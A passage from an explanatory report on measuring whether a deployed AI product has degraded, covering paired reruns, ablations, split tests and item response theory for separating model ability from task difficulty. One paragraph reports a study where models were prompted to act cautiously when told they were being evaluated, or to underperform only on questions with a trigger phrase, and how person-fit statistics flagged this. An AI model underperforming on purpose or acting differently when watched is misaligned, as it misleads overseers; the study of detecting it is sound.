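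Running each task several times reduces run-to-run variation, but the repeats do not count as extra tasks. If a team ran the 400 tasks ten times and got identical results each time, its disagreement counts would rise tenfold, to 360 and 200, and the p-value would be tiny, but the team would have learned nothing new. The correct method is to average the runs for each task and compare the averages. Kübler and colleagues do this with a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two versions' scores at random within each task and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. They used it on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B, with 24 runs per question. Limiting the model's context, the amount of text it can work with at once, to 32,000 tokens lowered its score by 7 points, and the test easily detected the drop.

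Repeated runs are also the only way to find out which tasks the system got worse at. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran each of 900 public test questions 50 times on each of three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. In every comparison between models, success rates rose reliably on some questions and fell reliably on others. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average on a set of olympiad mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, but success rates fell reliably on 6% of the problems.

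They then drew one run per question at random, as most teams would. 175 questions went from right to wrong, but only 87 of those were reliably worse. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found something similar with two versions of Llama 8B. Of 329 questions on which single runs disagreed, 83 showed no reliable change over ten runs, and the single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. The 36 tasks that only the old coding assistant solved are therefore good evidence of a net decline, but a poor list of what broke. An engineer who debugged them one by one would spend much of the time on failures that happened by chance.

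### Finding the component that changed

A rerun can show that the served system got worse without identifying which part is responsible. To find that part, a team can start from the old system, replace one component at a time (the model, the serving software, the system prompt, a tool or a default setting), and run the same tasks after each replacement. It can also start from the current system and undo the changes one by one. Engineers call these experiments *ablations*.

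Anthropic found the harmful length instruction in Claude Code by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each removal. Kübler and colleagues' 70B model scored 57% before 4-bit compression and 18% after. The drop was much smaller when they loaded the same compressed weights into different serving software, which suggested that a bug in the original software, and not just the compression, had lowered the score.

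Checking the harness is as important as checking the model. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on a set of real software faults in its developer's harness than in a public one.

Changing one component at a time can mislead when components interact. *Harness^2* (2026) describes an improved harness that raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 72.4% to 80.8% on a set of office, coding and web tasks. Removing the harness's skills (stored instructions for particular kinds of work) lowered the score by 5.3 points, removing its scripts by 3.7, and removing its prompt changes by 1.5. These drops total 10.5 points, more than the full improvement of 8.4, so the parts must overlap.

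The effect of a prompt or harness can also depend on what it is combined with. Anthropic's length instruction hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules. One Qwen model scored 93.6% with a harness that added a reviewer and 82.1% with one that made it search for the rules, while a DeepSeek model scored about the same in every harness. The evidence that harness effects differ between models was only suggestive (p = 0.07), but it is a reason to retest a prompt whenever the model changes.

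If two changes could explain a drop, a team can test all four combinations. Suppose the coding assistant got a new prompt and a lower default level of reasoning. The old system solves 280 of the 400 tasks, the new prompt alone gives 276, the lower reasoning alone 274, and both together 264. The separate drops are 4 and 6 tasks, but the joint drop is 16, so 6 of the lost tasks come from the combination. However, the standard error for a paired difference on 400 tasks is about 7 tasks, so neither separate drop could be distinguished from chance. Attributing a drop to particular changes usually takes more tasks or runs than detecting it.

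Testing the scoring rule takes much less compute, because the team can score the saved answers with both the old and the new checker without running the model again. Xu and Wu did this for an instruction-following test with a strict and a loose scoring rule. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring and by 0.04 under loose scoring, so nearly the whole decline was in exact formatting. Whether that is degradation depends on the user, since formatting errors that a person may not notice may break a program that reads the answers.

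### Keeping everything else the same

Any difference between the two runs other than the system under test can produce a false result. Zhuang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt template changed scores on a knowledge test by 2 to 10 points, while the largest change they saw from 4-bit compression was 3.2 points. Memory limits can also affect agents' results. On one task in Anthropic's tests of infrastructure noise, some models began by installing a large set of statistics packages, and under tight limits they ran out of memory before writing any code. A version that tends to start this way will look worse than its predecessor on a small machine, but perhaps not on a large one.

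The two versions should also run during the same hours, with their tasks interleaved. Xu and Wu ran their three models one after another over two weeks, so they can't fully separate differences between the models from changes in OpenAI's service during that time.

Agents that use live tools are harder to rerun, since a website or database may have changed since the first run. *Chronicle* (2026) proposes recording every model and tool call and replaying the recorded results, while running new code only at chosen points. On six recorded failures, full replay reproduced each run identically 20 times. Replay works well for checking a fix to the surrounding software. It helps less when the model has changed, because the new model may make a call that the old one never made, and the recording has no result for it.

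### Splitting live traffic

A team can also compare versions on real requests by sending a random share of users to the old version and the rest to the current one. Anthropic uses such A/B tests for Claude Code alongside its stored evaluations. Because users are assigned at random, both groups bring about the same mix of tasks in the same week. If requests get harder, both success rates fall, but the gap between them still measures the difference between the systems.

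The two groups attempt different tasks, so the paired formula doesn't apply. Detecting a fall from 70% to 66% takes about 2,130 tasks per group, as calculated earlier, and more if each user sends many related requests. Some teams may be able to combine the two methods by sending a copy of each live request to the other version and hiding its answer from the user. That restores the pairing, but it doubles the cost of those requests and is unsafe for an agent that sends emails or changes files.

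A split test has to be running when the drop happens. If every user moved to the new version on Monday and complaints arrived on Thursday, there is no comparison group for those days. The gradual rollouts that Anthropic promised after the Claude Code problems would create one, as long as the company picks the early users at random.

### What a rerun can miss

Sometimes the old version is no longer available. Developers often offer *snapshots*, fixed versions of a model that customers can call later, but eventually withdraw them. OpenAI's documentation lists a "shutdown" state in which a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. Users of a hosted chatbot may never have had access to an older harness.

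The remedy is to run the stored tasks ahead of time and save the answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tasks that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or the underlying documents change. With saved answers, a team can rescore old results under the current scoring rule, but it can't tell from them how the old system would have handled new tasks.

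A fixed set of tasks also becomes less sensitive as models improve, because a moderate decline may not show on questions that a model answers easily. Xu and Wu screened eleven benchmarks for questions that at least one of their three models answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, only 2 of 30 sampled questions qualified. With Cacioli's smaller models, more than half of the questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly in both versions.

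Old tasks may also have entered a newer model's training data, especially if they came from a public benchmark. The current system could then recall solutions to the old tasks while doing worse on new ones, and the rerun would not show the decline. Using recent private tasks reduces this risk.

The stored tasks can also differ from the traffic on which the system did worse. A set without very hard tasks can't show how the system now does on very hard ones, however many tasks it contains. Conditions of use can differ too. One of the Claude Code faults affected only sessions that users had left idle for more than an hour, so a test set of short, fresh sessions could not have triggered it. A team that sends its stored tasks straight to the model's API will miss any fault in the harness.

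Measuring no change does not rule out a decline, even on the stored tasks. If the 56 disagreements in the coding example had split 28 to 28, the measured change would be zero, but the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 3.7 points.

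## Putting model ability and task difficulty on one scale

A paired rerun needs the old system, or at least its saved answers to the same tasks. Examination boards rarely have that option because they can't give this year's pupils last year's exam, so a lower average could mean weaker pupils or a harder exam. Test designers handle this with *item response theory* (IRT), which puts test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Researchers have applied it to AI since at least 2016, with models as the test-takers and tasks as the questions.

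### From ability and difficulty to a chance of success

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and sets the chance of success to

P(success) = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. An AI model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two units higher. The unit is called the *logit* because θ − b equals the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)).

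The coding assistant solved 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. The log odds of success are 1.39 and −0.41, so if we set the assistant's ability to 0, easy tasks have a difficulty of −1.39 and hard ones 0.41. The formula then predicts that another system with an ability of 1 would solve about 92% of the easy tasks and 64% of the hard ones.

Under the Rasch model, if two AI models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds of success is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), which depends on their abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, but not on the task's difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that evaluators can therefore compare systems that attempted different tasks from the same calibrated set, provided the Rasch model fits the data.

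It often fits only roughly, because some tasks separate strong systems from weak ones much better than others do. The two-parameter model therefore adds a *discrimination* a for each task:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

With discrimination a = 2, a system whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a system one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. With a = 0.5, the rates are 62% and 38%, so a single result is much weaker evidence of the system's ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold between tasks within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

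Under the Rasch model, a system's estimated ability depends only on its number of successes. The two-parameter model weights each success by the task's discrimination, so two systems with the same success rate can have different estimated abilities. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which also allows for lucky guesses, estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6 for two LLMs that both answered 83.3% of a commonsense benchmark correctly. The LLM with the higher estimate did better on the harder questions, which also had higher discrimination.

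Both formulas assume that a single ability covers all the tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at coding breaks this assumption. On the eight safety benchmarks, one underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%. A single θ will therefore badly describe the decline of a coding assistant that loses one skill and keeps the rest.

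### Estimating both numbers from one table

The estimates come from a table that Stanford AIMS Lab calls a *response matrix*, with a row for each AI model, a column for each task and the result in each cell. Software looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. One common method starts with rough abilities, finds the difficulty that best fits each column, then holds the difficulties fixed and revises the abilities, repeating these two steps until the numbers stop changing. The table requires results for each task, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) urges evaluators to publish.

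The share of models that fail a task depends on which models attempted it, so this simpler measure of difficulty can be misleading. Suppose five of ten models with an ability of 2 solve one task, and five of ten models with an ability of 0 solve another. Both tasks have a failure rate of 50%, but their difficulties are 2 and 0, and the stronger models would solve the second task about 88% of the time. If every model attempted every task, the failure rate would rank the tasks in the same order as the Rasch model does. IRT has an advantage when some models have not attempted some tasks, as happens when people send their harder work to stronger models.

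Neither measure distinguishes a hard task from a broken one without further checks. If the answer key is wrong, good models' correct answers count as failures and the task looks difficult. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used 114 models to look for questions on which stronger models agreed with the key less often than weaker ones. A panel of strong models judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels.

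### Why one drop fits two explanations

Only the difference θ − b affects the chance of success, so, as Land and Bikel note, adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves the fit unchanged. They choose a scale by convention, pulling the average ability to 0 and the spread of abilities to 1. This convention is harmless within one table because it moves all the models together, but it can determine the result when we compare two weeks with different tasks.

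To keep the arithmetic simple, treat all the coding assistant's tasks within a week as equally difficult. A 70% success rate means θ − b = 0.85, and 62% means θ − b = 0.49. The difference fell by 0.36, and many combinations of ability and difficulty fit that fall:

| | Ability θ | Difficulty b | θ − b | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week one | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Week two, weaker assistant | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 62% |
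| Week two, harder tasks | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 62% |
| Week two, better assistant and much harder tasks | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 62% |

Two million tasks a week would pin down the 0.36 very precisely and still leave all three explanations standing. (With the example's actual mix of easy and hard tasks, a weaker assistant would have to lose about 0.42, since a change in ability has less effect on tasks that are very easy or very hard for it.)

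Fitting software will still return an answer. If it sets the average difficulty of each week's tasks to 0, the whole drop shows up as lost ability. If it holds the assistant's ability constant, the whole drop shows up as harder tasks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) takes the second approach to put 733 model versions on one scale across several years of benchmarks. That is reasonable for fixed versions, and the paper counts a model name as a new version each time its weights are updated. For a hosted product suspected of degrading, the same assumption would rule out degradation from the start.

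The ambiguity goes away when both systems attempt the same tasks. Under the Rasch model, dividing the number of tasks that only the old system solved by the number that only the current one solved gives an estimate of e^(θ_old − θ_new), whatever the tasks' difficulties. In the paired rerun of 400 tasks, the counts were 36 and 20, so the estimated loss of ability is ln(36/20), or 0.59. Comparing the overall success rates of 70% and 66% as though all 400 tasks were equally hard would give only 0.18. Most of the tasks were probably far too easy or far too hard for a modest loss of ability to change the result.

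### Anchor tasks and equating

Exam designers rarely give two tests to the same pupils, but they can put some of the same questions in both. *Equating* adjusts scores so that they mean the same on different versions of a test. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes the standard ways to collect data for it. In one design, two groups of pupils take different tests, X and Y, but both answer the same set of anchor questions. Scores on the anchors show how far the groups differ in ability. Any remaining difference between scores on X and Y comes from the difficulty of the tests.

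The coding team could do the same with 100 *anchor tasks*. It first estimates their difficulties by running many AI models on them. Every week it then runs the current assistant on the anchors, through the same harness as its live traffic, and estimates the assistant's ability with the difficulties held fixed. Suppose every anchor has a difficulty of 0. If the assistant solves 70 in both weeks, its ability has stayed at 0.85, so the live tasks must have become 0.36 harder. If it solves 70 in the first week and 62 in the second, its ability has fallen by 0.36 and the live tasks are as hard as before.

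Sometimes a team has calibrated the two periods separately, and each has its own zero and its own unit. The anchors' difficulties then give the conversion:

θ(old scale) = A · θ(new scale) + B

A is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties on the old scale divided by their standard deviation on the new one. B is the anchors' mean difficulty on the old scale minus A times their mean difficulty on the new one. Solvers can also link the scales. Li and colleagues calibrated large benchmarks in separate chunks and joined the chunks through the models, all of which had attempted every question. For the coding assistant, a snapshot of another model that attempted both weeks' tasks could link the two weeks.

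However, a small number of common solvers gives a poor conversion. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares seven systems' results on two versions of a benchmark from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete. A doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so adding a constant on the logarithmic scale would not have converted one to the other correctly. The paper estimates that evaluators would need about 23 to 31 common systems to detect a 10% departure from a constant shift.

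Each anchor's difficulty also has to stay the same over time. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that test designers repeat only some questions because human test-takers remember them. Similarly, anchors can become easier for AI models if they leak into the training data. A new version of a software library can also make an old coding task harder. If the estimated difficulty of three of 100 anchors suddenly changes and the others stay stable, the team can drop those three. But if most of the anchors leaked at once, the results would look just as if the assistant had improved.

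Some anchors deserve more trust than others. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), a paper on educational tests, gives more weight to anchors with more responses and removes those whose estimates have not settled. It also carries the error in the link through to the final comparison, because ignoring how that error relates to other errors misstates the uncertainty.

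Regrading a fixed set of answers can also reveal changes in the scoring. Some teams grade answers with a language model, which its provider may update. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), moving to a newer version of the same model family shifted essay grades by up to 13% of the scale. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts in the study.

### How small a change 100 anchors can show

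How precisely a set of tasks measures ability depends on its *information*. Under the Rasch model, a task contributes P(1 − P), where P is the system's chance of solving it, and the standard error of the estimated ability is

SE(θ) = 1 / √( Σ P(1 − P) )

If the assistant has a 70% chance on each of 100 anchors, the information is 21 and the standard error is 0.22. A fall of 0.36 is only 1.6 standard errors, even if the team knew the earlier ability exactly. In practice, the team also estimates the earlier ability from a run of 100 anchors, so the standard error of the change is 0.30. The chance of detecting a true fall of 0.36 at the 5% level is then about 22%.

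Reaching 80% power takes about 550 anchor tasks a week, the same number of live tasks needed to detect a fall in success rate from 70% to 62%. Anchors can separate ability from difficulty, but results on them vary by chance as much as results on any other tasks.

The p-value of 0.22 assumes that the assistant has an independent 70% chance of passing each anchor each week. Real systems are more consistent from run to run than that, so a team that has kept the individual results should also compare the two weeks anchor by anchor. With 14% disagreement, as in the earlier rerun, an 8-point drop on 100 anchors would mean 11 tasks lost and 3 gained. The exact two-sided p-value is then 0.057, which is much stronger evidence of a drop than the comparison of abilities gave but still misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

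Small tests are good enough to detect large changes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 40 questions to compare models' current ability with their past ability. In one experiment, a model was told in its system prompt that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This moved its estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits, and the 40-question check flagged 84% of such runs. When the prompt affected only one category of question, or only questions with a trigger phrase, the shift was 0.24 to 0.35 logits, about the size of the coding assistant's shift.

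For those cases they used *person-fit*, a statistic that measures how improbable a system's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated ability. A system that fails easy questions and passes hard ones gets a poor person-fit score even if its total looks normal. At a threshold that would flag 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged 80 to 100% of the selective runs. A product that has lost one skill might show a similar pattern, but the experiment tested only changes caused by a prompt.

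### Choosing tasks that carry information

Under the two-parameter model, the information a task provides about a system's ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the task's discrimination and P is the system's probability of success. The information is greatest when the system has an even chance of success, and it grows with the square of the discrimination. The table shows how many tasks of discrimination 1 are needed to reduce the standard error of an ability estimate to 0.20.

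| Chance of success on each task | Information per task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 119 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

A set of anchors that suited last year's assistant may therefore be of little use for measuring this year's. *Adaptive testing* deals with this by choosing the tasks during the test. The version in Li and colleagues starts with a question of average difficulty and updates the ability estimate after each answer. It then picks the next question at random from the five remaining ones that would be most informative at that estimate. The test stops once the standard error is small enough, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500.

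This can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Li and colleagues calibrated five benchmarks on results from more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 5,600 questions, tests averaging 41 selected questions gave ability estimates that differed from the full-benchmark estimate by a mean of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. These figures don't transfer directly to the coding assistant. The abilities in that work run from about −3 for nearly random models to 3 for very capable ones, so an error that hardly matters for ranking thousands of models could hide a decline in one product. The short tests also used the same recorded answers as the full estimates, so the reported differences leave out most of the variation that a fresh run would add.

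Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested a similar method on six language models at many points during training. They used scores on one benchmark to predict how a model would rank on another benchmark of the same skill. Adaptive testing cut the average error in rank from 20.0 places to 10.1 with 10 questions, but only from 9.1 to 8.3 with 500. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the method used fifty times fewer questions than random sampling, yet it predicted ranks better and fluctuated less. It also mostly avoided questions with wrong answer keys, since these tend to have low discrimination. A session of 100 random questions included 0.75 of them on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive session.

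Hofmann and colleagues also used the ability scale to score models on randomly chosen questions, to see which part of the method helped. With 500 questions, these scores fluctuated slightly more from one point in training to the next than plain accuracy did. The gain in stability therefore came from choosing the questions well, not from IRT scoring alone.

Adaptive testing has two drawbacks for detecting a drop. First, its advantage shrinks as tests get longer. On three of the safety benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, ten adaptive questions estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones. By 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A team looking for a shift of 0.36 needs hundreds of ordinary tasks, or fewer if they are very discriminating, so it should expect smaller savings than in the ten-question results. Second,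 if a system has declined, an adaptive test gives it different tasks than before. The team then can't compare results task by task, and its verdict depends entirely on the estimated difficulties being right.

### Difficulties estimated from a few dozen models

Tests for people typically draw on thousands of test-takers, but AI evaluations often have tens or a few hundred models and many thousands of tasks. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated the properties of questions in 11 benchmarks from the results of only 12 models.

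The information formula also applies to the difficulty of one task attempted by many models. At a discrimination of 1, the standard error of the difficulty is at least 2/√N, where N is the number of models, which gives 0.58 with 12 models, 0.20 with 100 and 0.06 with 1,000. The real errors are larger, since many of the models will be much too strong or too weak for the task. The models in a set of 100 are also rarely all independent, because many are closely related. Land and Bikel selected theirs so that no two had very similar patterns of right and wrong answers.

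Discriminations are even harder to estimate. If a question happens to split a dozen models perfectly, with every stronger model passing and every weaker one failing, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Picking the questions with the highest estimates therefore favours lucky splits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by dividing their models into two halves, picking the 25 most discriminating questions in one half and re-estimating their discrimination in the other. The new estimates were only 28% as high as the originals on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

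Suppose the coding team picks 100 anchors with an apparent discrimination of 2 and expects a standard error of 0.11. If the anchors' true discrimination is only 68% of that, the actual standard error is 0.16, and the team will be too confident about any change it finds.

Errors can also come from the statistical software. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of benchmark, group of models and estimation method. Traditional methods sometimes failed on very large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle them, but their rankings and estimates for individual questions became unreliable when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. The abilities of AI models often don't, because models tend to cluster by size and generation.

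Old calibrations are also less accurate for new models. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested it on later ones, the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.08–0.12 to 0.13–0.16. The problem is worst at the top of the scale. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if no model in the calibration group solved a set of questions, the data can't show which of them are harder. Measuring the newest assistants is most likely to require those questions.

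If the team runs the same anchors every week, an error in an anchor's estimated difficulty affects every week alike and largely cancels when two weeks are compared. Errors in the estimated difficulty of live tasks don't cancel, because those tasks are different each week.

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to every option, but evaluators usually keep only whether the chosen option was right. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, November 2026) fits the two-parameter model to the probability of the correct option where it is available and to right-or-wrong results elsewhere. This preserves the difference between a model that gives the correct option 55% and one that gives it 99%, both of which are usually scored as 1.

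Takayama and Shimizu simulated right-or-wrong results from 100 models. Adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the errors in the estimates of the questions' difficulty and discrimination slightly more than adding another 100 models without them. The gain depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and they chose that noise level for the simulation instead of measuring it from real services. But when they started with 100 models with probabilities and added right-or-wrong results, the estimates at first got worse.

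They then combined two public collections of MMLU results, one with probabilities and one with right-or-wrong answers. For the 22 models that appeared in both, estimated ability tended to be higher on the right-or-wrong data. A team that switched from one kind of data to the other between two periods could mistake this gap for a change in the model.

Many commercial services don't reveal answer probabilities, and models that reason before answering have no single probability to report. Coding tasks have no list of options to assign probabilities to. The nearest substitute is to run each model several times on each task and record the share of successes. Running twelve models ten times on every task makes each success rate less noisy, but the sample still contains only twelve models.

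## Estimating the difficulty of live tasks

Anchor tasks have a known difficulty because a team has already run many models on them. Live tasks have no such record, since a user may ask for a change to one particular program and the same request may never arrive again. The coding example has so far assumed that someone knew which of the 200 tasks were easy and which were hard, but in practice the team has to find a way to label them.

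### Why the assistant's own failures can't supply the label

The team can't use the assistant's own results to judge how hard the tasks are, although they are the easiest evidence to get. Suppose the team calls a task hard whenever the assistant fails it. The first week then has 60 hard tasks and the second has 76. In both weeks the assistant solves every easy task and no hard ones, so the whole drop would seem to come from harder tasks. The team would reach the same conclusion even if the company had swapped in a much weaker model.

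Krsteski and Meyer (2026) point out in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* that evaluators often estimate a task's difficulty from the number of steps an agent took or the time it needed. A degraded assistant may take more steps on the same task, which would make the task look harder.

Labels that a language model assigns after reading a whole session can also depend on how well the deployed model performed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It found large changes in the work, including a fall from 33% to 19% in the share of sessions spent fixing broken code. The model also rated how expert each user seemed, which matters for difficulty because sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate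 or higher. But the rating depended partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. If Claude got worse, its users would correct it more often and might look more expert. Rating only the user's opening message would avoid this.

A difficulty estimate is safe if it comes from a source that stayed the same over both periods and never saw the assistant's work.

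### Replaying live tasks on reference models

The most direct method is to run the live tasks on a *reference panel*, a fixed group of other models, and count how many solve each task. Open-weight models work well because the team can keep their files indefinitely. The panel must stay the same across the two weeks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) warn in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that estimates based on a population of AI systems shift whenever new systems join it.

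Suppose ten reference models, like the assistant, each solve 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. Replaying all 400 tasks from the two weeks on all ten models takes 4,000 runs. The estimated change in the panel's success rate then has a standard error of about 1.4 points, small enough to tell an 8-point difficulty shift from no shift. If the team can do only 1,000 runs, spreading them over all the tasks gives a more precise estimate. Running two or three models on every task gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, while running all ten on 50 tasks from each week gives about 4, because the mix of easy and hard tasks in the sample then varies by chance.

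The resulting table has many empty cells, but IRT works well on such tables. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to a table with results in only 51% of its cells. After they deleted half of those results at random, the new difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the originals. Gaps that aren't random could do more harm, for instance if a team runs its strongest reference models only on tasks that look hard.

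A small panel estimates the difficulty of a single task much less reliably than a weekly average. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models grade pupils' answers and estimated how difficult each answer was to grade. Difficulty estimates from two random halves of the models correlated at about 0.79, while estimates of the models' abilities from two halves of the answers correlated above 0.99.

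Like any calibration group, a panel can't measure the difficulty of tasks that none of its models solve. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their analysis of a cybersecurity benchmark because the estimates would have been unreliable.

Live work is also harder to replay than a benchmark. The team needs a copy of the user's files as they were at the time, and permission to run them through other models. A typical session in Anthropic's data has about four exchanges, and the user's later messages respond to what Claude has just done. Those messages may make no sense as replies to a different model, so a replay often can use only the opening request.

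### Human time and expert ratings

People can also provide estimates of difficulty, either through the time a task would take them or through an expert's rating. Liu and colleagues tested how well human time matches difficulty for AI models, using 170 of METR's tasks for which people with relevant knowledge had supplied completion times. Difficulty estimated from the models' results rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, which explained 81% of the variance. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human work.

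That is a close match, but the tasks ranged from single computer operations to long research-engineering projects. The match would probably be weaker for a product whose requests all take between ten minutes and an hour. On the cybersecurity benchmark, human times predicted from the models' results explained only 45% of the variance in actual times, although 92% of the predictions were between half and double the actual time.

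People don't normally redo live tasks to time them, so reviewers have to estimate the time from the request. They should see requests from both weeks in random order, without dates or outcomes, because a reviewer who knows that the second week went badly may overestimate the difficulty of its tasks. Expert ratings can also miss what is difficult for a model, as NIST found with the question writers' labels on GPQA-Diamond.

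### Predicting difficulty from the text

The cheapest method is to have a language model read the request and rate its difficulty. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) tested this on 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam. ENEM publishes official item response theory (IRT) difficulties based on real students' results. Ten language models rated each question from 1 to 10, and most of the models did so with eight different prompts.

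With their best prompts, seven of the ten models had rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.37 with the official difficulties, and the other three had correlations between 0.10 and 0.20. All ten underestimated difficulty, most by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by about three. Always guessing the average difficulty gave a typical error of 1.19 points, compared with 1.40 for the best model, but it can't be used to tell which of two questions is harder.

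When a team is trying to explain a drop in performance, the constant underestimate of difficulty matters little, because it largely cancels if the same model rates both weeks' tasks with the same prompt. The weak ranking matters more. The team also has to keep the prompt the same, since for several models a new prompt changed the results as much as a new model would. However, the test measured difficulty for students, and a question that is hard for a teenager may be easy for an AI model.

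Two studies of AI agents are closer to the coding example. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict the IRT difficulty of coding tasks from the request, the code repository, the tests and a reference solution. They report the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The program reached 0.76 to 0.84 on new tasks from familiar benchmarks and 0.67 to 0.74 on benchmarks it had never seen, while difficulties fitted to the agents' results reached 0.91 or more. Live requests rarely come with a reference solution, and the program did worse on three of the four benchmarks when it had only the request.

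These figures overstate how well the method predicts task difficulty, because an AUC over many agents also depends on knowing which agents are strong. Krsteski and Meyer gave every task in their data the same difficulty and still got an AUC of 0.72. Knowing which agents are strong doesn't help a team that is tracking one assistant, so Krsteski and Meyer measured how well predictions ranked tasks within each of 17 benchmarks. The predictions used features such as how uncertain small language models were when they read worked reasoning about the task. The rank correlation was 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on new ones. In a related test, the method put about 68% of pairs of tasks in the right order on familiar benchmarks and 60% on new ones, compared with 50% by chance.

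For 100 tasks, Krsteski and Meyer estimate that this method uses about 4 million tokens, compared with 100 million for ten agent runs on each task.

Comparing the predictions with a panel's results can also reveal broken tasks. One coding task in Krsteski and Meyer's data looked about average in difficulty from its description, but agents solved it only 9% of the time. An OpenAI audit had found that the description left out necessary information. A live request that looks ordinary but that the whole panel fails may have the same problem.

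### Scoring what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues replace the single difficulty number with 18 scales, each measuring one thing a task can demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or an understanding of other people's beliefs. A written rubric defines the levels from 0 to 5 and above. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved behind her back might score 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on all 18 scales. On a sample, its ratings correlated with the consensus of five people at 0.86 on average.

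A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions where no other demand is higher. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. The levels come from the rubrics, so they don't change when new models appear.

Zhou and colleagues used these ratings and each model's past results to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The average AUC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new kinds and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Each predictor covered only one model, so differences in strength between models could not inflate these figures, but differences in difficulty between benchmarks could. So far the ratings cover only text questions, few of which involve the many steps of an agent's work.

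One of the scales measures volume, the amount of work in a task. A request for ten simple sums, all of which must be right, takes no more mathematical skill than a request for one. But a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. If users start to put several small jobs into one request, the added difficulty would not show up in a rating of reasoning alone.

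### What errors in the labels do

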